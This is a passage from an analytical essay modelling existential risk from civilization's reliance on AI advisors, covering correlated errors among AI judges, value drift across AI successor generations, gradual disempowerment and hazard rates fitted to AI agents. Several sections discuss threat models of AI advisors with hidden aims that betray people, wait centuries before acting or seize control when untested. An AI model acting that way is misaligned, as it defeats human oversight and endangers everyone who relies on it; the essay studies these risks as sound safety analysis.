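*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of over 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Models used to grade other models' answers also marked shared mistakes as correct, and so overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

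*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using a different measure. It warns that as mistakes become harder to find, people may defer more to AI oversight, while the AI overseers' mistakes become more alike.

A panel of such models is less reliable than its size suggests, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The study counted as correct the answer that most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

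Kohli converts the average correlation between errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent votes, n/(1 + (n−1)ρ), where n is the number of models. With ρ at 0.39, nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models would be equivalent to more than 2.6. Some sentences were ambiguous, so the majority's answer was not always clearly right, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models counted as only about 2.7 votes. By a rougher estimate, panels of ten people counted as between 4 and 6.

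Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Five smaller open-weight models were right 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20.

The average error rate fell from 34% for the smaller models to 8% for the newer ones. If the errors had been independent, the chance that two judges were both wrong would have fallen 18-fold, from 11.6% to 0.6%. With the measured correlations, a rough calculation from the averages suggests that it fell only about 3.4-fold, from 16% to 4.8%. On a second set of 300 pairs, from a safety dataset, the newer models were only slightly more accurate, and the joint error rate hardly changed (about 19% for the smaller models and 21% for the newer ones).

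Forecasting is closer to the kind of advice a civilization would need. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models from different companies to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Part of this correlation comes from events that nobody foresaw, which make every forecaster wrong in the same direction even without a shared bias.

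Spiro also looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, to see whether the models' biases had spread to the people forecasting on the same platform. Spiro detected no such effect, although the test could easily have missed a small one. Those people were more accurate than any of the models, so they could still catch some of the models' errors, but a civilization that had depended on AI advice for centuries might have no such forecasters left.

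Diversity could lower β, but using models from several companies does not seem to add much diversity. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, but only 0.07 between a leading model and a small one. By a rough calculation from their figures, a second leading model would miss about 48% of a leading model's errors, while a small model would miss about 43%, even though it is wrong three times as often. The small model would also wrongly object to about a third of the leading model's correct answers. A civilization might accept that many false alarms if it used the check for only a few decisions per century. If different kinds of advisor, including people trained without AI, cut β from 10% to 1%, the joint failure rate in the table would fall tenfold.

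These studies all measure unintentional mistakes on small tasks, so they don't show whether advisors would betray people together. For mistaken advice, they support a slower decline in the hazard rate, and a minimum level only if some shared errors remain after every improvement.

### Drift over many generations

Advisors that train or choose their successors may pass on their aims with small changes. If nothing outside this chain of advisors corrects them, the changes can add up until an advisor's aims are dangerously far from the original ones, even though no single handover looked alarming.

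Suppose each handover moves the advisor's aims a typical distance of one unit in a random direction along a line, and a catastrophe follows when they are 100 units from where they started. Random steps partly cancel, so the typical distance after n handovers is √n. With 50 handovers a century, the chance of a catastrophe in the first ten centuries is about 1 in 70,000. The hazard then climbs for about 70 centuries and levels off at about 0.6% per century. These numbers are invented, but the example shows how drift can keep the hazard near zero for a long time, then raise it to a level where it stays. If every step went in the same direction, perhaps because each advisor slightly favoured successors that people found agreeable, the aims would reach 100 units in two centuries.

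The best reply is that even a weak correction would be enough to limit the drift. If each handover also removed 1% of the accumulated drift, the typical distance would never exceed about seven units, and a catastrophe within a billion years would be practically impossible. The typical distance would have the same limit if each step were 1% smaller than the last, which might happen if advisors kept getting better at aligning their successors.

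The correction has to come from something that does not drift with the advisors. A stored copy of the original goals might work if later advisors still interpreted it in the same way. Human judgment might also work, but people who learned their values from the advisors would drift with them and see nothing wrong. Drift is therefore a reason to expect a rising hazard or a minimum level only if civilization has no reliable, fixed standard to compare the advisors against.

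There is little direct evidence about drift over many generations. An experiment by Hossain and colleagues tested one step by which it could happen. They planted wrong labels in training data and kept only the examples on which enough AI judges agreed. Some wrong labels got through, and when a fifth of the labels were wrong, small models trained on the data preferred the better answers less strongly. However, how often they preferred the better answers did not clearly change, and nobody trained a second or third generation.

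### Questions without precedent

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne summarise Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) as the claim that continued technological development will probably produce something capable of causing an existential catastrophe. That danger belongs mainly in the background risk b, but it also affects the advice hazard a, because people will ask their advisors what to do about each new technology. An advisor's good record on nuclear weapons may be little evidence that its advice will be good on a technology that works quite differently.

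New technology can also give an advisor new opportunities for betrayal. In an essay on controlling the motivations of advanced AI, Carlsmith argues that the central difficulty is getting an AI to reject a chance to seize control when nobody can safely test whether it would. People have to infer this from its behaviour in safe situations, because they cannot observe, for example, how it would behave if someone had really invented nanotechnology. As AIs grow more capable, fewer situations are safe to test. Each time AIs face a new set of dangerous situations, the inference could fail again, and a catastrophic failure would leave no chance to learn from it.

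A small share of unprecedented decisions can keep the advice hazard from falling to zero. Suppose 4 of the 40 grave decisions in each century are unprecedented and each keeps a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe, while experience eventually makes the other 36 safe. The advice hazard then settles at 0.004% per century. With b at 0.01%, the 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 114v. If unprecedented decisions are ten times as dangerous, the hazard settles at 0.04% and the cut is worth about 32v.

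Carlsmith also gives the best reply, which is that success at the first leap is evidence that the general approach works, and a capable AI that people have made safe can help them with the next one. An AI also has to behave well only in the situations it will meet, not in every conceivable one. If this help makes each leap safer than the last, the hazard keeps falling, though probably more slowly than it would for familiar decisions. The argument from unprecedented questions supports a lasting floor on the hazard only if such questions keep arising and never become easier. If invention speeds up and the questions don't become easier, the argument supports a rising hazard. If civilization runs out of things to invent, the floor from new technology disappears.

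### Trust that raises the stakes

People will probably rely more on an advisor that has served them well. They may follow its advice more often, check it less and give up the alternatives that would help them recover from a mistake. In the earlier example, the chance of wrong advice was 2%, and the chances of people following it, missing the error and failing to recover were 50%, 10% and 1%, which made the chance of catastrophe 1 in 100,000. If the chance of wrong advice falls to 0.2% but the other three rise to 100%, 50% and 5%, the chance of catastrophe rises to 1 in 20,000.

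This effect is limited because none of the other three values can exceed 100%, so together they can multiply the original hazard by at most 2,000. If advisors became more than 2,000 times as reliable, the hazard would fall below its starting level however much people trusted them. Growing exposure can therefore cause a temporary rise or slow the decline, but it cannot create a minimum level if reliability keeps improving.

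Cappelen and colleagues make a more radical argument, that safety measures themselves may do harm. They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk from four feet up. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse one should expect the world to be.
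3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to the highly implausible conclusion that people should not provide the safety measures. They consider three ways to resolve it.

An optimist can reject the first premise by claiming that safety will improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, whose reliability has some practical limit. They add that near-perfect safety requires precise control, whereas harm does not, and that even if safety and danger grew at the same pace, chance fluctuations would eventually favour danger. If true, these claims would support a minimum hazard rate. But a limit on the reliability of each person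 or device need not limit the whole system if enough of them fail independently, so the dispute again depends on whether failures have common causes. In an endless future, the first premise also requires the chances of failure to have an infinite sum, so it assumes much of what is in question here.

A second reply is that restrictions on an AI might limit the damage it could do. Cappelen and colleagues think that widespread damage is harder to undo than to prevent, and that these restrictions might also delay a failure until AI is more powerful.

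The remaining reply, which Cappelen and colleagues call holism, is to consider more than the first failure. People might learn from it, or the benefits of AI before a disaster might outweigh the disaster. Cappelen and colleagues answer that lessons may come too slowly and that nobody can be confident about how the benefits and harms balance. Their answer on benefits is weaker when the failure is an existential catastrophe. Halving a constant hazard from 0.1% to 0.05% per century still leaves eventual catastrophe certain, but it doubles civilization's expected duration from about 1,000 centuries to 2,000. The delay is clearly good unless the later catastrophe is much worse than extinction.

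The argument is more convincing for failures that humanity could survive, which Cappelen and colleagues include by defining a failure as an event that kills at least 10,000 people. If such disasters have a 1% chance of happening each century and civilization cannot recover from one in a hundred of them, the existential hazard is 0.01% per century. If a safety measure cuts the chance of a disaster to 0.1%, but people then rely on AI so heavily that civilization cannot recover from half of the disasters, the existential hazard rises to 0.05% even though disasters are ten times rarer.

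The hazard can rise in this way while dependence is growing. Once every failure would be fatal, the stakes can hardly rise further, and better safety mostly delays or prevents catastrophe. So the argument supports a rise in the early period of reliance more than a rise that continues forever.

### Gradual disempowerment

The hazard could also grow without betrayal or any single disastrous piece of advice. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human work and thought. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also by being necessary to them. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. It would have much less reason to represent them if it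 lived on taxes from AI profits.

As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken. Companies that insist on human oversight may lose to competitors that hand more decisions to AI, and young people have less reason to learn skills that AI will soon provide. Losses in one area also cause losses in others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers.

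Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two economic outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may remain rich but lose control over what the economy is for. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to get land, energy and other necessities because AI systems outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that an irreversible loss of influence would be an existential catastrophe even without extinction. How much value would survive is less clear, since comfortable people with no say over the future might still have good lives.

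The process is hard to classify as misadvice or betrayal, because each recommendation could be sound for the person who asked for it. A company that replaces its managers with AI may do better, and so may each company that copies it, while people as a whole lose control. The process can still count towards the advice hazard when it happens through reliance on advice.

The hazard then depends on how long reliance has lasted. In the example with 40 grave decisions per century, people miss 10% of the errors in the advice they follow, and the hazard is 0.04%. If their ability to catch errors halves every five centuries while the advice gets neither better nor worse, the hazard rises towards 0.4% and levels off, because eventually they catch nothing. With b at 0.01%, the 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 4v, compared with 32v if people kept their original ability.

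One reply is that good advisors would notice the process, warn people and help them agree to keep important work for humans. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would manage this, because anyone who held back alone would lose out to competitors, and AI could give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

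Gradual disempowerment therefore supports a hazard that rises the longer people rely on AI advice, until they have little influence left to lose. If the advice kept improving, the hazard could still eventually fall, but people would no longer be able to check whether it had.

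## Calculating when the hazard is unknown

After weighing the arguments for a falling hazard against those for a minimum level or a rise, a modeller will probably have some credence in each of several values. If the true hazard lasts for many centuries, averaging those values and putting the result into the formulas for a known hazard gives the wrong answer, sometimes by a factor of a thousand.

### Averaging futures instead of hazards

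Suppose someone has 90% credence that the advice hazard a is 1% per century and 10% credence that it is one in a million, and that whichever value is true stays true forever. Without background risk, civilization can expect (1−a)/a centuries, which is 99 under the first hypothesis and 999,999 under the second. The expected future is therefore

0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 999,999 ≈ 100,000 centuries

The average hazard is 0.9%, and a civilization that really faced 0.9% in every century could expect only 110.

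The two calculations agree about the first century and then separate:

| Centuries | Average chance of survival under the two hypotheses | Chance of survival at a constant 0.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| 100 | 43% | 40% |
| 500 | 10.6% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 0.012% |
| 10,000 | 9.9% | 5 in 10⁴⁰ |

A constant 0.9% hazard puts civilization in danger in every possible history. Under the two hypotheses, there is a 10% chance that its advisors pose almost no danger, and this chance does not shrink over time. After 1,000 centuries, the 1% hypothesis adds almost nothing to the average chance of survival. The safer hypothesis has only 10% of the credence but accounts for 99.9% of the expected duration.

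Weitzman (1998) proved in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* that the same thing happens with uncertain interest rates. The present value of a dollar paid after t years at a constant rate r is e^(−rt), which has the same form as the chance of surviving t years at a hazard of r. When the rate is unknown, Weitzman averages these present values instead of the rates. The effective rate at time t is then an average of the possible rates, each weighted in proportion to its probability times its e^(−rt). The weight on every higher rate shrinks exponentially relative to the weight on the lowest, so the effective rate falls towards the lowest. Weitzman credits Christian Gollier and O. Azfar with similar results.

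Gollier later reached the opposite conclusion by averaging an investment's final value, which makes the effective rate rise towards the highest possible rate. Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, showed that the two methods agree once both adjust the probabilities for risk, and that the effective rate then falls. This puzzle doesn't arise for hazards because the chance of surviving t centuries is itself a probability, so by the rules of probability it equals the average of the chances under each hypothesis.

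The result depends on how long the hazard persists. If the hazard were redrawn at random every century, with the same 90% and 10% probabilities, civilization could expect 110 centuries after all. If it were redrawn every 1,000 centuries, the figure would be about 210. Weitzman similarly notes that if low interest rates last a very long time but not forever, the result holds for distant centuries but fails for later millennia.

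Background risk removes most of the difference. With b at 0.01% per century, civilization can expect 98 centuries under the first hypothesis and 9,900 under the second. The average is about 1,080, whereas using the average hazard gives 109. In the running example, the 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 17.3v, but averaging the hazards would give 1.8v.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* applies the argument to extinction risk in general. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng suggested that this was at least ten times too high. Someone who finds both figures equally credible should end up much nearer to Ng's. With half the credence on 0.1% and half on 0.01%, humanity's expected survival time is 5,500 years, the same as under a constant annual risk of 0.018%. The effective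 rate over the first thousand years is still about 0.045%, and it approaches the lower estimate only over much longer periods.

A modeller should average the value of an action in the same way, since other quantities may change along with a. In a world where AI is easy to align, the advice hazard might be tiny, but the risk in the perilous period would probably be lower too. If r were 2% per century under the safe hypothesis instead of 20%, the cut would be worth only 19v under that hypothesis, and the average would fall from 17.3v to 3.4v. One forum commenter describes the mistake of ignoring this link as borrowing the large reduction in risk from worlds that are always dangerous and the long future from worlds that were never dangerous.

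### Learning about a constant hazard

Suppose that civilization begins to rely on AI advice and survives. By Bayes' rule, the credence in the 1% hypothesis after n safe centuries is

0.9 × 0.99ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999999ⁿ)

One safe century barely lowers the credence in the 1% hazard, from 90% to 89.9%, because survival was very probable under both hypotheses. The credence falls to 77% after 100 safe centuries and to about 6% after 500, since a civilization facing a 1% hazard per century has only a 0.7% chance of lasting that long. A background risk that is the same under both hypotheses cancels out. Weitzman's formula would use these credences as the weights for the two hazards.

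The hazard an observer should expect in the next century falls with the credence, from 0.9% at the start to 0.77% after 100 centuries and 0.056% after 500. The actual hazard doesn't change, so if it was 1% in the first century, it is still 1% in the 501st. The expected hazard falls only because observers learn that they probably don't live in a world with a 1% hazard. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, makes the same point in a note on events that could end a civilization's influence on its future. If such events come at a fixed but unknown rate, the chance of one happening at a given time, provided none has happened before, falls as time passes.

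A civilization can reduce its risk by putting off a dangerous decision if its advisors are improving, but if people are only learning about a constant hazard, the decision will be just as dangerous later. They also can't count on lasting long enough to learn, since the chance of reaching the 500th century is only 10.6%.

Confusing the two can also lead a modeller to count the good record twice, by averaging the survival chances under the two hypotheses and also making the hazard fall within each one because of that record. The averaging alone gives the same result as using one hazard curve that falls from 0.9% as observers learn.

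A run of safe centuries is evidence only against hypotheses that made trouble likely during that time. Suppose the original credences were 85% for the 1% hazard, 10% for the one-in-a-million hazard and 5% for a treacherous advisor that would do nothing before the 1,000th century. After 500 safe centuries, the credence in the treacherous advisor rises to about 32%, because such a run is very unlikely under the 1% hazard but certain if the advisor is waiting.

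### The gamma prior

Two hypotheses are a crude summary of most people's uncertainty. A modeller who thinks that a constant hazard λ could have any positive value can describe the possibilities with a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ) and whose mean is α/β. At hazard λ, the chance of surviving t centuries is e^(−λt). To update on t safe centuries, Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

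λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ) × e^(−λt) = λ^(α−1) e^(−(β+t)λ)

The result has the same form, with β + t in place of β. Its mean is the hazard an observer should now expect:

α/(β+t)

So each safe century adds one to β. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, give this formula and the average chance of surviving t centuries, which is (1 + t/β)^(−α). Sozou (1998) used the idea earlier, in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, to show that uncertainty about a constant risk can explain why people in experiments discount delayed rewards as if the risk of losing them fell with the delay. According to *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), Sozou's analysis included an exponential prior, which is a gamma distribution with α = 1.

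With α = 1 and β = 100, the expected hazard is 1/(100+t). A hazard that actually falls along this curve gives practically the same chances of survival, so survival alone cannot show whether the advice became safer or was safe all along. Distinguishing the two requires other evidence, such as measured failure rates of AI systems.

The expected hazard falls faster when the modeller is less certain at the start. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, write the formula in terms of α and the prior mean. If the mean is 1%, the expected hazard halves after 100 centuries when α is 1, but only after 10,000 when α is 100, because the prior is more concentrated around 1%. As α grows without limit, the uncertainty disappears and the expected hazard stays constant.

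The expected duration depends on α even more. It is finite only if α is above 1, as it is for a hazard that really falls along such a curve. Schultheis and colleagues prove this condition for the value of a steady stream of rewards. A prior with α = 2 and β = 200 has the same mean, 1%, as one with α = 1 and β = 100, but the first gives an expected duration of 200 centuries and the second an infinite one. The second gives more probability to hazards very close to zero, where a modeller has least evidence. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* reports a similar problem with damage from climate change. If the discount rate for future harm is uncertain and has even an infinitesimal probability of being close to zero, the expected harm can approach infinity.

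With a background risk of 0.01%, the two priors give expected durations of about 184 and 404 centuries, as do hazards that actually fall along these curves.

### Apparent improvement among survivors

The loss rate in a population of civilizations can fall even if none of them becomes safer, because those with the highest hazard tend to be lost first. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 civilizations that depend on AI advice, 900 face a constant hazard of 1% per century and 100 face one in a million. In the first century about nine are lost, a rate of 0.9%. After 500 centuries, about six of the 900 remain, along with all of the 100, and the rate has fallen to 0.056%. A historian with only the totals might wrongly conclude that civilizations had learned to use AI safely.

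Demographers call such differences *frailty*. *Using a penalized likelihood to detect mortality deceleration* describes how human death rates rise exponentially over most of adult life. Frailty models predict that the rise slows at the oldest ages, because only the most robust people live that long, but researchers have not always detected this slowdown in real data. If frailty has a gamma distribution at the start, it has one among the survivors at every later age. *Information measures and design issues in the study of mortality deceleration* adds that in many models frailty among survivors approaches a gamma distribution even if the initial distribution is different. This makes the gamma prior less arbitrary than it looks, though the value of α still depends on how much of the original distribution lies near zero.

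In a forum discussion of Thorstad's work, a commenter considers a single dangerous event at an unknown date. Sailors have a 50% chance of falling overboard when they put up a sail and are otherwise safe, but nobody knows when they will try. The commenter estimates the chance of an attempt with Laplace's rule of succession, which gives something that has not happened in n trials a 1/(n+2) chance of happening on the next. One century has passed without an attempt, so the chance of an attempt in the next century is 1/3, and after N more quiet centuries it is 1/(3+N). The risk of a fall is half the chance of an attempt, or about 17% for the next century. As estimated today, the risk of a fall in the single century that begins 100 centuries from now is about 0.01%.

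While the sailors wait, the estimate falls, but putting up the sail remains just as dangerous. Once the sail is up, the danger is over, so they have a 50% chance of never falling in. By contrast, if the advice hazard is constant and above zero, catastrophe is eventually certain, no matter how low the estimate becomes.

### How small a credence is enough

Since the safest hypothesis dominates, a small credence in a near-zero hazard can restore the astronomical value of reducing existential risk, but only if the total hazard, and not just a, is near zero. In the running example, a credence of ε in a later total hazard of h adds about 0.016ε/h times v to the value of the 10% cut. A 10% credence in a hazard of 0.01% adds 16v, as does a one-in-a-million credence in a hazard of one in a billion. But if b is fixed at 0.01%, a one-in-a-million credence that a is zero adds less than a thousandth of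 v, because the total hazard is still 0.01%.

The dispute is therefore largely about how fast credence should shrink as the hazard gets lower. If each tenfold fall in the hazard reduces the credence at most tenfold, each further fall adds at least as much value as the one before, so the total has no limit. If each tenfold fall reduces the credence by at least some fixed factor greater than ten, the total is finite. For the gamma prior, the total is finite only when α > 1.

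*Extinction risk and longtermism* claims that one could reasonably assign a 5% or 10% probability to something ensuring humanity's long-term survival, in which case longtermists need not appeal to tiny probabilities. When a reader asked why it should be 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, the reply was that this was a subjective judgement and that 0.5% seemed too low. That answer is honest but gives the figure little support. The figure is also a credence about all risks together, so anyone who uses it here must believe that it covers an advisor on which civilization depends.

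In a forum reply, Thorstad accepts Ord's claim that a one-in-a-million credence in a strong version of the time of perils could be enough on many assumptions. But he thinks the credence has to come from an argument. Few quantities in nature rise and then fall almost to zero and stay there, so without a specific reason to expect this, he would give it less than one chance in a million, perhaps less than one in a billion.

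Another commenter replied that the alternatives are also surprising. Humanity's long history shows that existential risk can't always have been high. If it is high now, it will either stay high or fall again, and the commenter saw no reason to think a fall very unlikely. A critic pointed out that a fall would help longtermists only if the perilous period were short and the risk afterward very low. The commenter then conceded that the starting credence might be between 10% and 0.1%. These arguments provide little evidence about a, because no past civilization has depended on AI advice. A credence in a near-zero advice hazard has to rest on mechanisms such as advisors that improve their successors.

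Thorstad also cares which kind of safety people find credible. Risk might fall by a factor of 10,000 and stay low most of the time, but occasionally return to its present level. Suppose that under the one-in-a-million hypothesis each century also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of bringing a 20% risk. Without background risk, civilization can then expect about 5,000 centuries under that hypothesis instead of a million, and the average over the two hypotheses falls from 100,000 to under 600. Optimists therefore need evidence that the hazard could become low and would then stay low permanently.

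Thorstad says longtermists keep having to drop zeros from their expected-value estimates, and a small credence in the time of perils adds to the number dropped. A credence of one in 100,000 removes five zeros, and doubts about the moral theory, or about whether the future will be good, remove more. This reply works only if the discounts together cancel the longtermists' original advantage, so Thorstad has to estimate them as carefully as his opponents have to defend their credences.

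Some philosophers would also lower the credence because we live so early. If humanity lasted long enough for a million times as many people to live as have lived so far, it would be surprising to find ourselves among the first millionth. *Universal Doomsday* (Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin, 2013) analyses this for a universe with many civilizations. If every value for the fraction of civilizations that are long-lived is equally likely beforehand, the chance that ours is long-lived falls from 50% to about 7%. Priors that allow for many separate threats can bring it down to a few in a million. The effect vanishes if we reason as though we were chosen at random from all the people who might have existed, and Gerig and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether we should.

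### Objections to relying on tiny probabilities

Someone who accepts the credences may still refuse to act on them. Tarsney finds that the case for longtermism is robust for people who simply maximize expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Letting such probabilities decide everything is called fanaticism, and Ord acknowledges that his own theory of infinite value is fanatical in this sense.

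People also disagree about how small the probabilities are. One of the journal's reviewers told Tarsney that the chance that humanity will settle space at great speed, or capture most of the energy of stars, might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thinks this is overconfident but admits that the evidence doesn't clearly rule it out. If the probability were that low, no payoff in these models would be large enough to matter.

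A simple alternative treats every probability below some threshold as zero. The 10% credence in the two-hypothesis example would still count, but the 16v from a one-in-a-million credence in a hazard of one in a billion could disappear. Those who favour a threshold have to explain where it lies and why a slightly larger probability should count in full. Tarsney has tried to derive one from how uncertain people are about the value of everything their action doesn't affect. The more uncertain they are, the lower the threshold. On this view, even opponents of fanaticism should probably put existential risk first when doing so maximizes expected value, though Tarsney calls the case borderline.

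The probability that the advice hazard is almost zero is different from the probability that one donation makes the difference. Tarsney roughly estimates that spending a million dollars on reducing existential risk would improve humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by about 2 in 10¹⁴. A donor could therefore be 10% sure that the advice hazard is almost zero and still be acting on a tiny probability.

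## Estimating the hazard from the record of AI systems

Experience so far is a limited alternative to credence for estimating the advice hazard a. AI advice has not yet caused an existential catastrophe, but a clean record supports only a weak claim unless it is very long. Researchers have measured many lesser failures, though these are far from the kind that matters here.

### What a record without failures can show

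Suppose each of n independent trials has the same chance p of failure. The chance that none of them fails is (1−p)^n. To find the highest p that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1−p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in 3/n appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were higher than about 3/n, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance, so 3/n is approximately the *95% upper bound*. The approximation is good once n is above about 30.

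Showing that *a* is below 0.1% per century therefore takes about 3,000 centuries without a failure. Showing that it is below about 0.006%, as it must be for the 10% cut in this century's risk to be worth 100*v*, would take about 50,000 centuries. Counting decisions instead of centuries doesn't help, because showing that the risk is below 1 in 100,000 per decision takes 300,000 grave decisions without a catastrophe, or 7,500 centuries at 40 decisions per century.

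People have used AI chatbots widely for about four years. Even if they had depended on chatbots for every grave decision in that time, the upper bound on the hazard would be 53% per year.

The true hazard may be far below the bound. But updating a uniform prior on p with the clean record gives almost exactly the same bound. A much lower bound requires a prior that already favours low hazards, and that prior must be justified by something other than the record.

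### Why many copies are not many trials

A company can run thousands of copies of an advisor at once, but 3,000 copies working for one century supply the 3,000 centuries only for failures that occur independently in each copy, such as a chance slip in one conversation. If training has given the advisor a hidden aim, every copy has it, so the 3,000 copies are a single trial of whether the aim is there. The copies also all run during the same century, so a flaw that matters only after someone invents a particular weapon goes untested if nobody invents it in that time.

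Even a weak correlation between the copies' failures removes most of their value as evidence. By the formula Kohli used to convert correlated judges into independent votes, 3,000 copies whose failures have a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about 10 independent ones. As a rough guide, ten trials without a failure give an upper bound of 26% on the probability of failure.

Repeated attempts by the same AI tend to end the same way. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian of data from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. When one model attempted one task several times, all the attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts had been independent. Much of this is presumably because some tasks are easy for a model and others are beyond it. Even so, it is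 difficult to count copies of an AI as separate advisors, because asking the same advisor the same question again mostly produces the same mistake.

### Hazard rates fitted to AI agents

Researchers have fitted hazard rates to one kind of AI failure, the failure to complete a task. METR gives AI agents tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and measures each task's length by how long a human takes to complete it. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

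Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human task time. The time horizon T is then a half-life, and the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T)

If the hazard is constant, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, had a 50% success horizon of 59 minutes, which implies a hazard of about 1.2% per minute. At that rate, it should succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

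A constant hazard rate makes sense if a task consists of many steps and failing any one of them ruins the whole task. It also suggests that agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes. Humans did better on long tasks than the model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks lasting an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours if the hazard is constant, but they actually succeeded on more than 20% of tasks of that length.

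In a blog post, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a *Weibull* curve, which lets the hazard change as the task goes on:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls over time if κ is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton found values of κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. More capable models had lower hazards overall, but their hazards did not fall faster during a task. In February 2026, Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew his claim that the rate was constant.

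Such a decline would still be too slow to allow indefinite survival. On a Weibull curve the hazard falls as 1/t^(1−κ), or 1/t^0.4 when κ is 0.6. The finite-sum test requires an exponent above 1, which no Weibull curve can have.

Hamilton also found that the Weibull curve fits the data about as well as METR's own curve, the log-logistic, with each doing better on seven models. But according to Ord, the Weibull curve predicts that agents are 99% reliable only on tasks up to a twentieth as long as the log-logistic predicts. He calls these 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that comparing the curves at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally fairly independent ones. A limit of 1 in 100,000 is ten times stricter than a 0.01% failure rate.

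### Zhao's method of repeated runs

Ord noted in 2025 that tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty, and that mixing them could make a constant hazard look like a falling one. This is the frailty effect again, with tasks in place of civilizations. Zhao proves that if METR's curve is shallow enough, such a mix could have produced it whether each task's hazard is constant, falling or rising. In a simulation where every task had a constant hazard, fitting a Weibull curve gave a κ of 0.53, which wrongly suggests a steep fall.

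Zhao's remedy is to look at several runs of the same task. Let H be the hazard that an agent accumulates over a whole task, so that one run succeeds with probability e^(−H). If the runs are independent, two of them both succeed with probability e^(−2H), which is also the chance that a single run succeeds on a task with twice the accumulated hazard. That task is twice as long if the hazard rate is constant, more than twice as long if the rate falls during a task, and less than twice as long if it rises.

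For example, suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of single runs on 30-minute tasks, and two runs both succeed 45% of the time. If single runs succeed 45% of the time on 60-minute tasks, this indicates a constant hazard. Reaching that rate at 120 minutes instead would indicate a falling hazard, and at 42 minutes a rising one. Zhao writes the ratio of this second length to the original 30 minutes as 2^(1/k), where k plays the role of κ within a single task. The hazard falls when 1/k is above 1 and rises when it is below 1.

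Zhao applied the method to two releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. No model in either release had a 95% interval for 1/k entirely above 1, so the repeated runs give no sign of a falling hazard. Zhao stresses that this failure to detect a fall is not evidence that there is none. In the older release, the intervals for all five of the most capable models were entirely below 1. GPT-5, for instance, had an estimate of 0.30 and an interval from 0.12 to 0.54.

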